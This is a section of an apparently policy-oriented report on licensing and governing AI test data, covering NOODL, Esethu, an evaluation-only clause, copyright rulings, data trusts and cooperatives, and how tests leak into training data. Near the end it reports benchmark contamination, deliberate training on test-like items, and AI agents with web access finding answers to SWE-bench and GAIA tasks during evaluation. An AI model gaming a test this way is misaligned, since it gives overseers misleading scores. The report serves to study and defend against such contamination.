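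NOODL has different terms for developing and high-income countries. A developing country is any country that the World Bank does not class as high-income, a definition that also appears in an older licence for developing nations in the database of AboutCode. CIPIT's *The Nwulite Obodo Open Data License*, from the Kenyan research centre that helped to write the licence, sets out its main terms:

- Users in developing countries may use, change and share the data without paying, but only within developing countries. They must credit the provider and release adapted versions under NOODL or a compatible licence. Before sending data to anyone in a high-income country, they must check where the recipient is.
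- Users in high-income countries must pay a royalty or provide some other benefit before they use the data.
- Recipients may not add restrictions when they pass the data on.
- A user who breaks the terms loses all rights automatically but regains them by correcting the breach within 30 days.
- If a country becomes high-income, users there have five years to comply with the new terms.

The licence lets the dataset's provider decide what benefit it wants, which could be money, access to computers or a share in the research. In *noodl An experiment in equitable data licensing*, a report for the think tank Open Future, Tarkowski (2026) finds this part underdeveloped and asks for examples. A company cannot know what the provider wants until it makes contact. Okorie and Omino want that contact because it makes the community a party to the use of its data, but some companies will choose another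 dataset instead.

The published accounts also differ on commercial use. According to Okorie and Omino, users in developing countries may sell products based on the data only outside Africa and the developing world. Tarkowski finds no general restriction on commercial use in the legal text. A Kenyan company that wanted to sell a Dholuo dictation app in Kenya would need to know which account is right.

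Sorting users by national income produces some odd results. Tarkowski points out that Chinese companies are exempt from the duty to provide a benefit, because China was not in the high-income class when he wrote in April 2026. Under NOODL, Alibaba could use data without providing a benefit, while a small disability charity in Poland would have to provide one for the same data. If China moved up a class, the grace period would give its companies another five years before the duty applied. Classifying users by size or revenue would fit the licence's purpose better, though a small provider would find that harder to check than an address.

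### Esethu

The South African company Lelapa AI and its partners wrote the Esethu licence. *The Esethu Framework* (Rajab, Aremu and colleagues, 2025) applies it to ten hours of recordings by eight isiXhosa speakers. Anyone may use the recordings for research and other non-commercial purposes under a Creative Commons licence, CC BY-NC-SA. Commercial users must ask for a separate licence and pay a fee, which the owners waive for African businesses. A business counts as African if it is registered and headquartered in an African country, or if its largest shareholding is African.

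This structure avoids the conflict in the disability organisations' licences because it leaves the Creative Commons text unaltered and grants the extra permission in a separate contract. Esethu is also more specific than NOODL about money. The contract between the dataset's owners requires them to spend all commercial income on producing more language data, but the published extracts give the speakers no right to enforce this requirement.

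Rajab and colleagues project that reinvested fees could expand the dataset from 10 hours to 893 in a year, but their stated assumptions do not seem to support this. They assume monthly income starts at 1 percent of the original production cost and grows by 20 percent a quarter, which adds up to about 16 percent of that cost over a year. At the original cost per hour, that income would pay for less than two more hours of recordings.

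### How many datasets use NOODL?

At least four datasets had used NOODL by April 2026, and the number is higher if new versions and Mafoko's separate parts count individually. Tarkowski describes the licence as applied to only one, Maseno Centre for Applied Artificial Intelligence's *DhoNam* (2025), which contains 51 hours of speech in Dholuo, a Kenyan language. In *Mafoko*, Marivate, Dzingirai and colleagues (2025) chose NOODL for a collection of South African technical vocabulary, which they released as the *Mafoko Companion Dataset* on 31 October 2025, seven weeks before DhoNam. The other two are later collections of translated texts from Cameroon, the Institute of African Digital Humanities' *Bamun-French Parallel Corpus* (2025) and *Adamawa Fulfulde* (2026).

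Two of the four datasets licensed under NOODL are intended partly for evaluation. Marivate and colleagues propose Mafoko as a benchmark for machine translation, and the Adamawa Fulfulde collection is meant for benchmarking as well as training. NOODL therefore already covers some evaluation data, though not safety tests.

These projects have also changed NOODL's terms in practice. CIPIT's *NOODL* describes royalties or other benefits as compulsory for users outside developing countries, but DhoNam's page only encourages users in developed countries to form partnerships that help Dholuo speakers. The same page forbids users to reshare the dataset, which NOODL allows. The Adamawa Fulfulde page goes further and forbids copying, modification and use for generative AI without the owner's permission. Both pages present these additions as terms the user agrees to, so the additions may work as a contract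 alongside the licence. However, a user who reads both the page and the licence still gets contradictory instructions.

### Do these licences enclose a commons?

When Okorie and Omino proposed NOODL, advocates of openness objected that it would put conditions on material that everyone should be free to use. The objection has some practical force, because each new licence makes datasets harder to combine. Marivate and colleagues, for example, had to leave a glossary of 100 robotics terms under its original licence because that licence was incompatible with NOODL. A researcher in a high-income country studying ten datasets may have to negotiate ten different benefits.

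Tarkowski replies that NOODL keeps the main features of an open licence, and that identical terms favour whoever already has the most computing power. He quotes the policy writer Paul Keller, who describes such licences as "efforts to shore up the commons under adverse conditions". The Mozilla Foundation, which supported NOODL's development, commissioned Tarkowski's report. The evidence that open licences cause harm is also weaker than it first appears. Okorie and Omino's main example is a story they composed from conversations with researchers and entrepreneurs, in which a large technology company turns free African language data into a tool that the people who contributed the data cannot afford.

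The argument is different when the data is a test. Many companies can train on the same speech recordings without using them up, but a test loses much of its value once one important developer has trained on it. A ban on training therefore preserves the test for everyone else. The objection still applies to limits on who may run the test or publish results, because those limits stop outsiders from checking models.

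### What changes when the data is a test?

NOODL and Esethu mainly address who profits from training data. A licence for test data more urgently needs to separate evaluation from training. Choksi and colleagues' worksheet combined the two in one tick box, "AI training and evaluation". The table applies each set of terms to the patients' 400 cases.

| Terms | A US chatbot company tests its model | The US company trains on the cases | A Kenyan company trains on the cases | Someone reposts the cases |
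|---|---|---|---|---|
| CC BY-SA | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| NOODL | After providing a benefit | After providing a benefit | Allowed, but rules on selling are unclear | Allowed within developing countries |
| Esethu | Probably needs a paid licence | Needs a paid licence | Needs a licence, free of charge | Allowed for non-commercial purposes |
| Evaluation-only | Allowed | Forbidden | Forbidden | Forbidden |

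Under NOODL and Esethu, a company pays the same to check its chatbot for dangerous advice as it would to train on the cases, so some companies will not run the test. Both licences also let people repost the data, which increases the chance that a developer's software will collect it. NOODL's 30-day period for correcting a breach also makes little sense, because a developer cannot easily remove the effect of 400 cases from a finished model.

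NOODL leaves the benefit undefined, so a community could ask a developer to publish its score and explain within three months what it will do about the failures. That might be worth more to patients than a royalty, but the benefits suggested for DhoNam are tools, jobs and education.

For the 400 cases, an evaluation-only term might read:

> You may use these cases only to test AI models. You may not use them, or reworded or translated copies, to train or adjust a model, including a model that grades other models. You may test each version of a model once. You may write your own training examples about the same medical dangers. You may not publish the cases or pass them on. Before you send them to a model that another company runs, you must get that company's written promise not to keep them or train on them. If you break these terms, you must tell us within 14 days and say so wherever you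 report the affected model's score.

The ban on reworded copies goes further than copyright, so it needs a contract. The limit of one test per version makes it harder for developers to keep adjusting a model until its score rises, though they could get round it by giving every small change a new version number. The clause about other companies covers an ordinary way for a test to leak, since a researcher who sends a question to a commercial chatbot also sends it to the company that runs the chatbot.

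The association should also want developers to fix the problem, so the term lets them write their own examples about painkillers and kidney disease. This will make some scores harder to interpret, because a developer could write examples that closely resemble the test without copying it. But forbidding developers to teach their models a medical fact would be absurd and probably unenforceable.

Existing terms of this kind tend to be narrower. Users who download GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions on Hugging Face, must agree not to reveal its examples online. Users of GAIA, a test for AI assistants also on Hugging Face, must not reshare it outside a private or gated page. Both rules are meant to keep the questions out of training data, but neither directly forbids users from training a model on them. The Adamawa Fulfulde page bans generative AI but describes the data as suitable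 for training translation models. OpenAI did promise verbally not to train on FrontierMath.

### Training without permission

A no-training clause has little force as a copyright condition where the law lets developers train without permission. In the US, that depends on fair use, which courts decide by weighing the purpose of the copying, the nature of the work, the amount copied and the effect on the work's market. Courts have reached different results for AI training.

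On 29 September 2026 the Third Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled against ROSS Intelligence, which had used case summaries from the legal publisher Westlaw to train a competing search tool. According to The Rio Times's *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training* (2026), the court held that this was not fair use, but it distinguished the tool from generative AI. The ruling would help the patients' association most if a testing firm used the 400 cases to build a rival safety test or automatic grader. A chatbot company could argue that it does not compete with the association and that its product is generative.

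Two federal judges in California ruled for AI companies in June 2025. In Bartz v. Anthropic, Judge William Alsup held that training on lawfully bought books was fair use but that keeping a library of pirated ones was not. Anthropic later settled the piracy claims for $1.5 billion. How a developer obtains test cases may therefore matter as well as how it uses them. A company that knowingly takes them from someone who broke the terms of gated access would probably be in a weaker position than one that finds them on an open website.

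In Kadrey v. Meta, Judge Vince Chhabria ruled for Meta because the writers suing it had not shown enough harm to the market for their books, but he added that such copying will often be illegal. An owner enforcing a no-training clause would therefore need evidence of harm. The association has an argument the novelists lacked, because a test becomes less useful once a model has trained on it, while a novel remains just as readable. If hospitals had been paying for certificates based on the cases and stopped because the scores had become meaningless, the association could point to lost income. This argument appears to be untested, and the California rulings do not bind other courts.

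European Union law gives a no-training clause more force. Article 4 of the 2019 copyright directive lets anyone copy lawfully accessible material for text and data mining (automated analysis) unless the owner has reserved that right. For material on the open web, the reservation should be machine-readable. A Hamburg appeals court held in December 2025 that a photo agency's ban in ordinary prose had not met this standard in 2021. The association should therefore put its opt-out both in the licence and in a form that web crawlers recognise. This may be difficult on a platform such as Hugging Face, which controls its site's instructions to crawlers.

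Article 3 lets universities and other research organisations mine material for scientific research whatever the owner's terms, even if the owner has opted out. A European university with lawful access to the cases could therefore copy them for research that involved training a model. The article does not allow the university to publish the cases, and it does not cover a company training a commercial chatbot.

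### Who would enforce the terms?

To win a claim over training, the association would first have to discover that a developer had used its cases, which is difficult without access to the training data. Okorie and Omino acknowledge that people who publish data under an open licence may be unable to trace those who break it. Creative Commons would not help with a lawsuit, because it provides no legal services. Most communities would need a lawyer willing to work for free, or a larger body, such as a data trust or cooperative, that could act for several of them.

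The association would also have to own the rights. Local Contexts' *TK Licenses* describes an attempt that began in 2008 to create licences for Indigenous cultural material. The organisation found that the immediate problem was material whose copyright Indigenous people did not hold, often because an outsider had made the recording. It turned to labels that explain a community's rules without claiming legal force. A patients' association could avoid this problem by getting each volunteer, before publication, to sign over their copyright or give the association an exclusive licence.

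Even a successful claim might bring in little money. Contract damages usually reflect financial loss, and a voluntary group that gives its test away may have lost nothing that a court can easily price. The association could ask users to agree in advance to pay damages based on a reasonable estimate of what writing new test cases would cost. In the US it could also register the copyright before publication, which allows a court to award up to $150,000 per work for deliberate infringement, even without proof of loss. But if the association published the 400 cases as a collection, a court would probably treat them as one work and make only one award.

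National borders are a further obstacle, since copyright claims normally depend on where the copying took place. Getty Images dropped the training claim in its English lawsuit against Stability AI because it lacked evidence that the training had happened in the UK. A Kenyan organisation might therefore have to sue in California, under the law least favourable to it.

Getting copies taken down is much easier. If someone posts the cases on another website, the association can send the host a copyright notice, and large platforms usually respond without a court order. This works only if the licence forbids reposting. CC BY-SA allows it, provided the person who posts the copy gives credit and keeps the licence.

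Okorie and Omino want governments to set and enforce a standard for how AI developers use other people's data. The EU's AI Act is a step in this direction. It requires companies that sell general-purpose models in the EU to have a policy for respecting copyright opt-outs, and the European Commission enforces this requirement. A community that cannot afford a lawsuit could at least complain to a public regulator, though it would still need some evidence that the developer had ignored its terms.

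## Can a data trust or cooperative decide on a community's behalf?

Once a community has written a licence, somebody has to answer developers' requests for access, handle users' reports of mistakes, and perhaps have a lawyer write to anyone who breaches the licence. A patients' association run by volunteers could hand this work, along with the rights in its 400 cases, to a permanent body. That body would then decide for everyone, including members who disagree with it.

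### What a data trust holds

A trust is a legal arrangement in which one person, the settlor, puts in an asset and another, the trustee, must manage it for the benefit of others, the beneficiaries. English courts developed trusts in the fourteenth century, partly to help crusaders who had transferred their land to someone else while they were away.

In *Bottom-up data Trusts*, Delacroix and Lawrence (2019) proposed using trusts for personal data. People would pool their legal rights over their data, such as the right to get a copy or have it erased, and an independent trustee would exercise those rights for them. The contributors would usually be both settlors and beneficiaries. Delacroix and Lawrence wanted many trusts with different terms, so that people could pick one that suited them and switch later.

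The trustee's central duty is loyalty. Trustees may take payment for their work, but they may not profit from the trust or let their own interests conflict with the beneficiaries'. They must also be impartial, prudent and open. If a beneficiary sues, the trustee has to prove it met these standards, and a court can intervene. Delacroix and Lawrence conclude that a company with a business interest in people's data cannot be their trustee, because it also has duties to its shareholders. By the same reasoning, an AI developer could not be the trustee of a test of its own models. If Epoch AI had held the FrontierMath problems in trust for the mathematicians, it would have had to account to them for its contract with OpenAI.

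A data trust holds rights over data, not the data itself. A legal report for the Open Data Institute argued that data is not property and so cannot be held in trust. Delacroix and Lawrence reply that trusts routinely hold things with no physical form, such as a bank balance, which is only a right to be paid. The distinction matters for tests because an English court held in Oxford v Moss (1978) that the confidential information in an exam paper was not property. The association could still put the copyright in its test cases into a trust, along with its contractual rights against anyone who had signed a non-disclosure agreement. But the trustee would gain no powers that the association had lacked, so a developer could still write similar test cases.

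Choosing a trust's beneficiaries is harder when the trust holds a test than when it holds personal data. Twenty volunteers wrote the cases, but most of the patients the test protects will never hear of the association. In English law, a private trust needs beneficiaries whom the trustee or a court can identify. A trust for patients in general would normally have to be a charity, and a regulator or the Attorney General, rather than individual patients, would then enforce most of the trustees' duties.

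### Cooperatives and intermediaries

A data cooperative gives its members votes. According to *Data Cooperatives* (2025), it looks after data it does not own, under rules that its members govern. In many countries its directors owe their duties mainly to the organisation, so a member who loses a vote has a weaker claim in court than a beneficiary whose trustee was disloyal. Delacroix and Lawrence would allow a trust's terms to require constant consultation with members, which would make it work much like a cooperative with stricter duties.

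At MIDATA, a Swiss health data cooperative founded in 2015, each account holder decides which studies may use their records, while members vote collectively on how the cooperative is run.

The European Union's Data Governance Act regulates data intermediaries, which connect people or organisations that have data with those who want to use it. An intermediary doesn't need a licence, but it must notify a national authority before starting work. It must stay neutral, may not use the data for its own purposes, and must keep the service in a separate legal entity from its other business. An intermediary that handles individuals' data for organisations should also act in those individuals' best interests. A data cooperative counts as an intermediary under the Act if its members are individuals or small businesses and its main aims include helping them exercise their rights.

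| | Data trust | Data cooperative | EU data intermediary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides on access | The trustee, within the trust's terms | Members or the board they elect | Whoever supplies the data |
| Main duty | Loyalty to the beneficiaries | Usually to the cooperative as a whole | Neutrality, and individuals' best interests when it handles their data |
| What an unhappy member can do | Ask a court to review the decision | Vote, stand for the board or leave | Complain to the authority or stop supplying data |

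A body that holds safety tests may fall outside the Act. The Act's recitals exclude services that focus on copyright-protected content and services that do not aim to create commercial relationships. A charity that lent out 400 written test cases for free might fit both descriptions, and its members would then have to rely on trust law or the charity's own rules.

The Act may also change. The European Commission has proposed voluntary trust marks for intermediaries in its Digital Omnibus, a package meant to save small companies money. The digital rights network EDRi objects in *The Digital Omnibus reopens the EU data acquis* that voluntary registration would leave the label with little substance. In June 2026, two European Parliament committees published a draft with new rules on intermediaries, according to MLex's *Data intermediation, Data Act expanded in EU lawmakers' Digital Omnibus draft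 report* (2026). The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced that the member states agreed their own position on 21 October. Negotiations with Parliament have not begun.

### Rights that people cannot hand over

The main legal obstacle to the 2019 proposal was the EU's data-protection law, the GDPR. It lets people appoint a non-profit body to complain to a regulator or go to court for them, but does not mention appointing one to exercise their rights to see, move or erase their data. Delacroix and Lawrence therefore thought that trusts needed new legislation. The later Data Governance Act lets intermediaries help people use these rights, but its recitals state that the rights are personal and that nobody can waive them. Open Future's *Data cooperatives in Europe* (2022) summarises an argument by four researchers that cooperatives can therefore govern only non-personal data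 collectively.

This is less of a problem for test data, because an invented patient has no data-protection rights and the volunteer who invented her can transfer the copyright. But a case based closely on a member's own illness could identify that member, especially if the disease is rare. The member could sign away the copyright and still object to the use of their medical history. The trustee should therefore change or remove identifying details before accepting a case. Delacroix and Lawrence would also have trustees check that what people contribute is theirs to give, which matters if a volunteer has written about a relative.

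Trusts that hold personal data could lose some of their bargaining power under the Digital Omnibus. The member states want to let developers process personal data for AI without consent, on the ground of "legitimate interest", according to KIberblick's *Daten-Omnibus* (2026). The right to move data from one organisation to another applies only where the organisation holding the data relies on consent or a contract, so a trust could not use it against a developer that relied on legitimate interest. The text may still change, as KIberblick reports that Parliament expects to settle its position in February 2027.

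### The argument from South Africa

A trust protects people only if they can hold the trustee to account. In *Data trusts to support participatory data governance in South Africa?* (2022), Research ICT Africa doubts that most South Africans could. At least 16 million South Africans live under customary legal systems, which settle disputes through community-led processes. Many people know little about their data rights or do not trust the formal courts, and data-protection authorities across Africa lack the staff and money to supervise a new kind of institution. A trustee could therefore sell access to a community's data with little risk of a challenge, and the gains could go to "an elite few".

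Research ICT Africa adds the objection that colonial authorities also claimed to be trustees for the people whose land they took. The United States government, for example, managed land and income in trust for hundreds of thousands of Native Americans and could not account for the money. In 2009 it agreed to settle their lawsuit, Cobell v. Salazar, for $3.4 billion. The case took thirteen years, even though the beneficiaries had every formal right against their trustee.

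The South African argument is a prediction and describes no data trust that failed in this way. It does not reject collective control. The article begins with the stokvel, a South African savings club whose members pay into a shared pool and take turns drawing on it, as a model for managing something valuable together. It also warns against relying on customary structures, because many are patriarchal, and suggests forming new communities around a shared interest such as women's rights. *African data trusts*, a longer paper on the same question, also finds significant limits to importing trust models from elsewhere.

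Much of this applies outside Africa too. Few members of a British patients' association could afford to sue a trustee over a chatbot test. Cheaper remedies, such as published decisions, fixed terms of office and a right to dismiss the trustee by vote, would protect them better in practice.

### Collective authority over Indigenous data

Indigenous data sovereignty is the claim that an Indigenous people has authority over data about its members, lands and culture. It differs from the usual model of research ethics, in which each participant agrees to take part and the researcher then controls the results.

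First Nations in Canada set out this claim in 1998 in the OCAP principles, now a registered trademark of the First Nations Information Governance Centre. The letters stand for ownership, control, access and possession:

- **Ownership:** a community owns its information collectively, much as a person owns their personal information.
- **Control:** First Nations may control research about them at every stage, from the first plan to the final use of the data.
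- **Access:** they must be able to get data about themselves wherever it is held, and to decide who else may have it.
- **Possession:** they should physically hold the data, because this is the practical means of protecting their ownership.

Suppose 200 members of a First Nation write test questions about how chatbots describe their ceremonies, and they all sign consent forms. Under OCAP, a university would still need the Nation's agreement before publishing the questions. OCAP's principle of possession also goes further than a licence because it concerns physical control, and a community that uploads its test to a company's server in another country no longer has sole physical control of it.

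The Global Indigenous Data Alliance published the CARE principles in 2019: collective benefit, authority to control, responsibility and ethics. They are a response to the open-data movement, whose FAIR principles cover whether data is findable, accessible, interoperable and reusable but not who gains from its reuse. CARE recognises individual rights to consent alongside collective ones, so a community's approval does not oblige any member to contribute.

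The OCAP and CARE principles are not statutes, although a funder or university can make them binding by contract. Their force also depends on existing institutions. A First Nation has a government and membership rules, and the OCAP principles express its jurisdiction. People with kidney disease have no government of their own, so a patients' association that invoked the CARE principles would still have to explain who had given it authority over other patients' data.

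### The Mozilla Data Collective

The Mozilla Data Collective is a platform where communities share datasets on terms they choose. The Mozilla Foundation, the non-profit behind the Firefox browser, launched it in November 2025. Axios' *Mozilla establishes AI data-sharing collective* (2025) reports that it began with recordings from more than a million people. By May 2026, more than 190 organisations had shared over 600 datasets in more than 300 languages, according to the Mozilla Foundation (2026). The foundation says the platform's thousands of users include public laboratories, journalists and technology companies, but it does not name any of them.

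The Mozilla Data Collective is closer to a marketplace than to a cooperative, despite its name. A dataset's supplier, either a person or an organisation, sets the licence and can charge a fee. Users must accept the licence before downloading the data. Since May 2026 suppliers have also been able to make users request access, and to approve or refuse each request. SiliconANGLE's *Mozilla Data Collective seeks to build AI's data economy around trust* (2026) reports that the platform reviews every organisation and dataset before accepting it, and rejects uploads whose suppliers lack the rights.

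The supplier has to do most of the enforcement. Under Mozilla Data Collective's *Terms of Service* (2025), the licence is a contract between the supplier and the user, and Mozilla is not a party to it. Mozilla may monitor users but does not have to. The Collective's founder, E.M. Lewis-Jong, told Axios that ways to enforce custom terms did not yet exist but that the Collective was trying to build them. Mozilla can suspend a user's account, which may deter a small company that needs more data, but a large developer that has already downloaded a test has little to lose.

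Several of the terms would cause difficulty for the patients' association:

- Mozilla receives an exclusive licence to host the data unless the supplier opts out, so by default the association might be unable to place a copy with a university.
- Suppliers need written approval to upload protected health information or material that is toxic, hateful or harmful. Safety tests often contain such material on purpose.
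- If a failure by Mozilla exposed the cases, its liability to a supplier that had paid nothing would generally be limited to $100.

These terms date from November 2025, before the Collective became a separate British company in May 2026. The company calls itself "mission-locked", meaning its governing rules tie it to giving communities control over their data. That commitment concerns the company's purpose, and the 2025 terms do not create a trustee's duty of loyalty to any particular community.

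Neither MIDATA nor the Collective was set up to hold evaluation data. The *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) between the Mozilla Foundation and GFOSS, a Greek open-source group, describes the Collective as a platform for AI training data. Letting users download datasets suits that purpose, but evaluation data would be safer with a steward that kept the data and ran the tests itself.

### Who may speak for a community?

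Anyone who opens an account for an organisation must confirm that they have authority to bind it. This confirmation does not show that the organisation speaks for the wider community, and the platform leaves that question to its suppliers.

*Who is the public?* (Dai, 2026), written after a workshop at the University of California, Berkeley, on using public feedback to evaluate AI, discusses the same difficulty. The public could mean a system's users. Dai's own research draws on posts in a Reddit forum about ChatGPT, which show real concerns in the users' own words, but ChatGPT users are a very particular public. Researchers can instead recruit people for studies and polls that ask detailed questions. A typical academic study pays up to $10 an hour, less than the minimum wage in 30 US states, and workshop participants could not say how this affects who takes part. Researchers can also accept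 reports from anyone who wants to send one, as *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (Dai, Raji and colleagues, 2025) proposes for systems already in use.

Each definition would produce a different group of kidney patients. Some people who ask chatbots about painkillers don't know that their kidneys are damaged. A recruited panel would include mostly people with a diagnosis and free time, and those who send reports would often be people whom a chatbot had already misled. All of them could supply good evidence about harm, but none could sign a contract on behalf of other patients without authorisation, such as an election or a membership agreement.

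Even an authorised body has to deal with disagreement over access. As generative AI spread, some contributors to Common Voice, Mozilla's collection of volunteer speech recordings, still favoured fully open licences, while others wanted more control or payment, according to SiliconANGLE. Axios reports that some communities want their data used only in their own region or only for research, and others accept commercial use except by technology giants.

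Letting each contributor decide, as MIDATA does, works poorly for a test. Suppose each of the twenty volunteers wrote 20 cases and six refuse a developer's request. The developer would receive 280 of the 400 cases. If those six had written all the cases about kidney disease, a chatbot could pass the remaining test and still give dangerous advice about ibuprofen. A test needs one decision about the whole set, even though some contributors will dislike it.

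### A veto for representative organisations

One way to protect a minority is to let it temporarily stop a release. Mushkani (2026), in *Prompts for Public-Sector LLMs Should Be Governed as Commons*, proposes this for the standing instructions that public bodies give to language models. For example, a city might instruct a model on how to summarise residents' comments on a new road, and the wording can affect whose concerns appear in the summary. Mushkani would keep these instructions in a shared repository with a record of who wrote each one and why it changed.

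The repository can operate under three sets of rules. In the open version, any registered contributor can propose a prompt. In the curated version, maintainers check each prompt and make sure the collection covers different groups and places. The veto version also lets designated organisations, such as a disability group, quarantine a prompt they consider harmful. The prompt then stays out of use until reviewers accept, change or reject it by a set deadline, and the repository records the outcome.

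Mushkani tried this with community groups in a large North American city. Participants wrote 443 prompts, which software expanded to 3,317 by paraphrasing them and adding scenarios. One language model then judged 50 short dilemmas about streets and public space, using prompts chosen under different rules. Twelve people, two from each of six groups, rated on a seven-point scale how acceptable the answers were to their own group.

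| Source of the prompts | Average acceptability | Spread between groups (standard deviation) |
|---|---|---|
| One author | 4.35 | 0.86 |
| Curated collection | 4.92 | 0.44 |
| Curated collection with veto | 5.48 | 0.66 |

The veto produced the highest average, but the groups differed more than under curation alone. With two raters in each group, one unusual person could account for much of that difference. The share of answers that proposed a compromise rose from 24 percent with a single author to about half with the shared collections. Such answers could help in a public consultation but be unhelpful in an emergency.

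Mushkani also reports that the average time to deal with a harmful output fell from 30.5 hours under open rules to 5.6 hours with the veto. These figures come from an invented log of 50 incidents for each set of rules, so they test the procedure's design, not how fast a real city would respond. The pilot used one model and one set of dilemmas, and Mushkani presents it as an illustration and does not claim that the effects would hold elsewhere.

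The quarantine rule would suit evaluation data. A patients' group could suspend a case whose reference answer had become medically wrong, or block the release of cases that made a member identifiable. But the veto only delays a decision, and the proposal leaves open who should choose the organisations that hold it. Mushkani acknowledges that well-funded groups could dominate the repository. A repository of tests would also have to give up most of its openness. Mushkani allows a repository to publish its records while restricting the prompts, and a steward of tests could likewise publish its decisions and keep the questions secret.

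### Members who withdraw

Ordinary trust law gives a settlor no right to take an asset back unless the trust's terms include one. A volunteer who transferred the copyright in 20 test cases and later fell out with the trustees could complain but not reclaim them. This helps keep the test stable, but it could also discourage people from contributing, particularly if they have already seen other organisations misuse their data.

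Delacroix and Lawrence want people to be able to leave one trust for another, but don't say what a trust owes a departing member when several people's data is mixed. Mushkani would drop a withdrawn prompt from future releases and keep a record that it existed, accepting that other people's copies may survive. Data-protection law can give a stronger right if a case contains personal data, although researchers in the EU may refuse to erase data when erasure would seriously impair their work.

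Withdrawing cases from a test also affects old results. If a chatbot failed 100 of 400 cases and a volunteer then withdraws 20 of the failed cases, its failure rate drops from 25 to 21 percent, although the chatbot has not improved. The steward should give the smaller test a new version number and retest older models on it before comparing them with newer ones. It should also tell volunteers before they contribute that it cannot remove a case from a model already trained on it.

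### The 400 cases in a trust

Suppose the volunteers transfer their copyright to an English charitable trust with three trustees. The trust's purpose is to protect patients from dangerous medical advice from chatbots. A developer offers £40,000 for a copy of all 400 cases. It promises in writing not to train on them and says it could correct the worst answers within a month.

The association asks its members, and they disagree. Some want the developer to have the cases at once because people are asking its chatbot about painkillers every day. Others fear that the cases will leak into training data and that the developer will then advertise a meaningless score. A smaller group wants nothing to do with AI companies.

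One trustee does paid consulting for the developer, so the duty of loyalty requires that trustee to stay out of the decision. The £40,000 would belong to the trust, and the trustees could spend it only on the trust's purpose. If they believed that access would protect patients, they could not refuse simply because they dislike AI companies. The duty of prudence would stop them from sending the file on a verbal promise like the one OpenAI gave Epoch. They would need a contract and some technical advice on how the cases might leak.

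The trustees' duties do not settle the question that divides the members. Quick access might prevent injuries this year, while secrecy would preserve an independent check on every company's chatbot for longer. Two honest and careful trustees could disagree about which does more for patients. An English court would normally ask whether the trustees had acted in good faith, used their powers properly and considered the relevant facts, but it would not make the choice for them. The members' vote would not bind the trustees unless the trust's terms made it binding.

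A private trust for the twenty volunteers, in which other patients would have no say, might lead to a different answer. In Cowan v Scargill, a 1984 case about the mineworkers' pension fund, the judge held that when a trust exists to provide financial benefits, the beneficiaries' best interests are normally their financial interests. If the volunteers had set up their trust to earn money from the cases, its trustees would be under pressure to take the £40,000, or £2,000 each for the volunteers.

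The association could settle much of this when it writes the trust's terms. The terms could let a developer see 100 cases and keep the other 300 as a held-out set. A larger release could require two-thirds of the members' votes, with a 60-day pause if a designated patients' group objected. The developer would get enough examples to understand the problem, and the trustees could use the held-out cases to check whether the developer had fixed it. Members might still disagree, but everyone would know before contributing how disputes would be resolved.

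### Who pays for the steward?

The Mozilla Foundation has committed up to $10 million to its Data Collective and had spent $5 million of that by May 2026. Suppliers keep all of any fee they set, and users pay the platform another 5 percent. Users would have to buy $100 million worth of data for this charge to bring in $5 million, and the payment system had not yet opened in June 2026. Mozilla's money covers a platform for hundreds of datasets, so a trust that manages only one test would cost far less, but it would also have fewer ways to raise money.

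Much of the work recurs with every request, because someone has to check who the applicant is, agree a contract and answer members' questions. If a panel of twelve spends 90 minutes on a request, that alone takes 18 hours of members' time. Trustees may also need insurance against claims. Delacroix and Lawrence ask who would pay, and whether public money should support trustees as it supports doctors in some countries.

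Access fees would give the steward a financial reason to approve requests for data. The recitals of the Data Governance Act warn against business models that encourage people to share more data than is in their interest. Trustees who needed £40,000 to pay the trust's administrator would find it hard to refuse the developer, even if none of them gained personally. A grant would avoid that pressure until it ran out.

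Several communities could share the costs. Delacroix and Lawrence describe an arrangement in which one trust stores and manages data while another decides how people may use it. Ten patients' associations could pay for one secure server, one lawyer and one administrator, and each could keep its own trustees and access rules. They would save more if they merged completely, but the other members could outvote people with a rare disease on the use of their own test.

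## How do tests get into training data, and can anyone detect it?

A steward can refuse every request for a test and still lose control of it, because tests can enter training data in many ways that involve no request. Some leaks begin with a careless volunteer or a helpful journalist, and others happen while someone is running the test.

### The routes

Developers collect much of their training data by downloading web pages in bulk. If one of those pages contains a test and the developer does not filter it out, the next model trains on it. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) also lists blog posts, teaching materials and written-up solutions as sources, since they often keep a question's structure even when they change its wording. If a newspaper printed the ibuprofen case to explain the patients' association's work, any developer could download it.

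Removing the original file does little once people have copied it. According to *LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant* (Al-Lawati, Lucas and colleagues, 2026), new benchmarks quickly spread to other repositories, discussion forums and derived datasets. Safety tests can also overlap with training data because both draw on the same public collections. *PsychoSafe* (2026), which trains models to refuse harmful requests in a psychologically informed way, found 37 of the 440 prompts from SORRY-Bench, a public safety test, in its own training set. It removed them and tested with the other 403. Otherwise, its score would have partly reflected memorization.

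Running a test on a commercial chatbot can also leak it, because the company receives the cases. Developers commonly promise business customers not to train on what they send through a programming interface. Their promises to users of free chat services tend to be weaker, so a volunteer who pastes cases into an ordinary chat window takes a bigger risk. The prompts do not contain the reference answers, but if a second company's model grades the replies, that company receives the rubrics as well.

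Paraphrases are harder to filter out. *A Survey on Data Selection for Language Models* (2024) describes filters that search for runs of 13 matching words. A reworded or translated case would pass these filters. In *Silicon Bureaucracy and AI Test-Oriented Education*, Song, Yan and colleagues (2026) list other material that exact matching misses, including fragments of solutions and artificial variants of a question. They also mention distillation, in which a developer trains a new model on an existing model's output. If the existing model had memorised the 400 cases, the new model could learn parts of them even though its developer had never seen the file.

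Some developers deliberately train on items similar to those in a test. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) calls this "benchmaxxing" and keeps "benchleaking" for training on the test items themselves. The evaluation-only term suggested earlier allows some benchmaxxing, because it lets developers write their own examples about the same dangers. But a model trained on such examples may learn little beyond the format of the test. When researchers changed the requirements or starting code of 89 familiar programming tasks, the success rate of Kimi K3.1 Pro, a Chinese model, fell from 83.8 to 68.0 percent, though some of the changed tasks may simply have been harder.

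An AI agent with web access can also look up the answers during the test. *Measurement-First Auditing of Agentic Leaderboards* (Yang, Qin and colleagues, 2026) reports 40 web searches for 20 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a programming test. Thirty-five searches returned a page linked to the task in the first ten results, and seven led directly to the answer. The paper also cites records of 29 visits by agents to copies of GAIA, the AI assistant test that users must not reshare on open pages.

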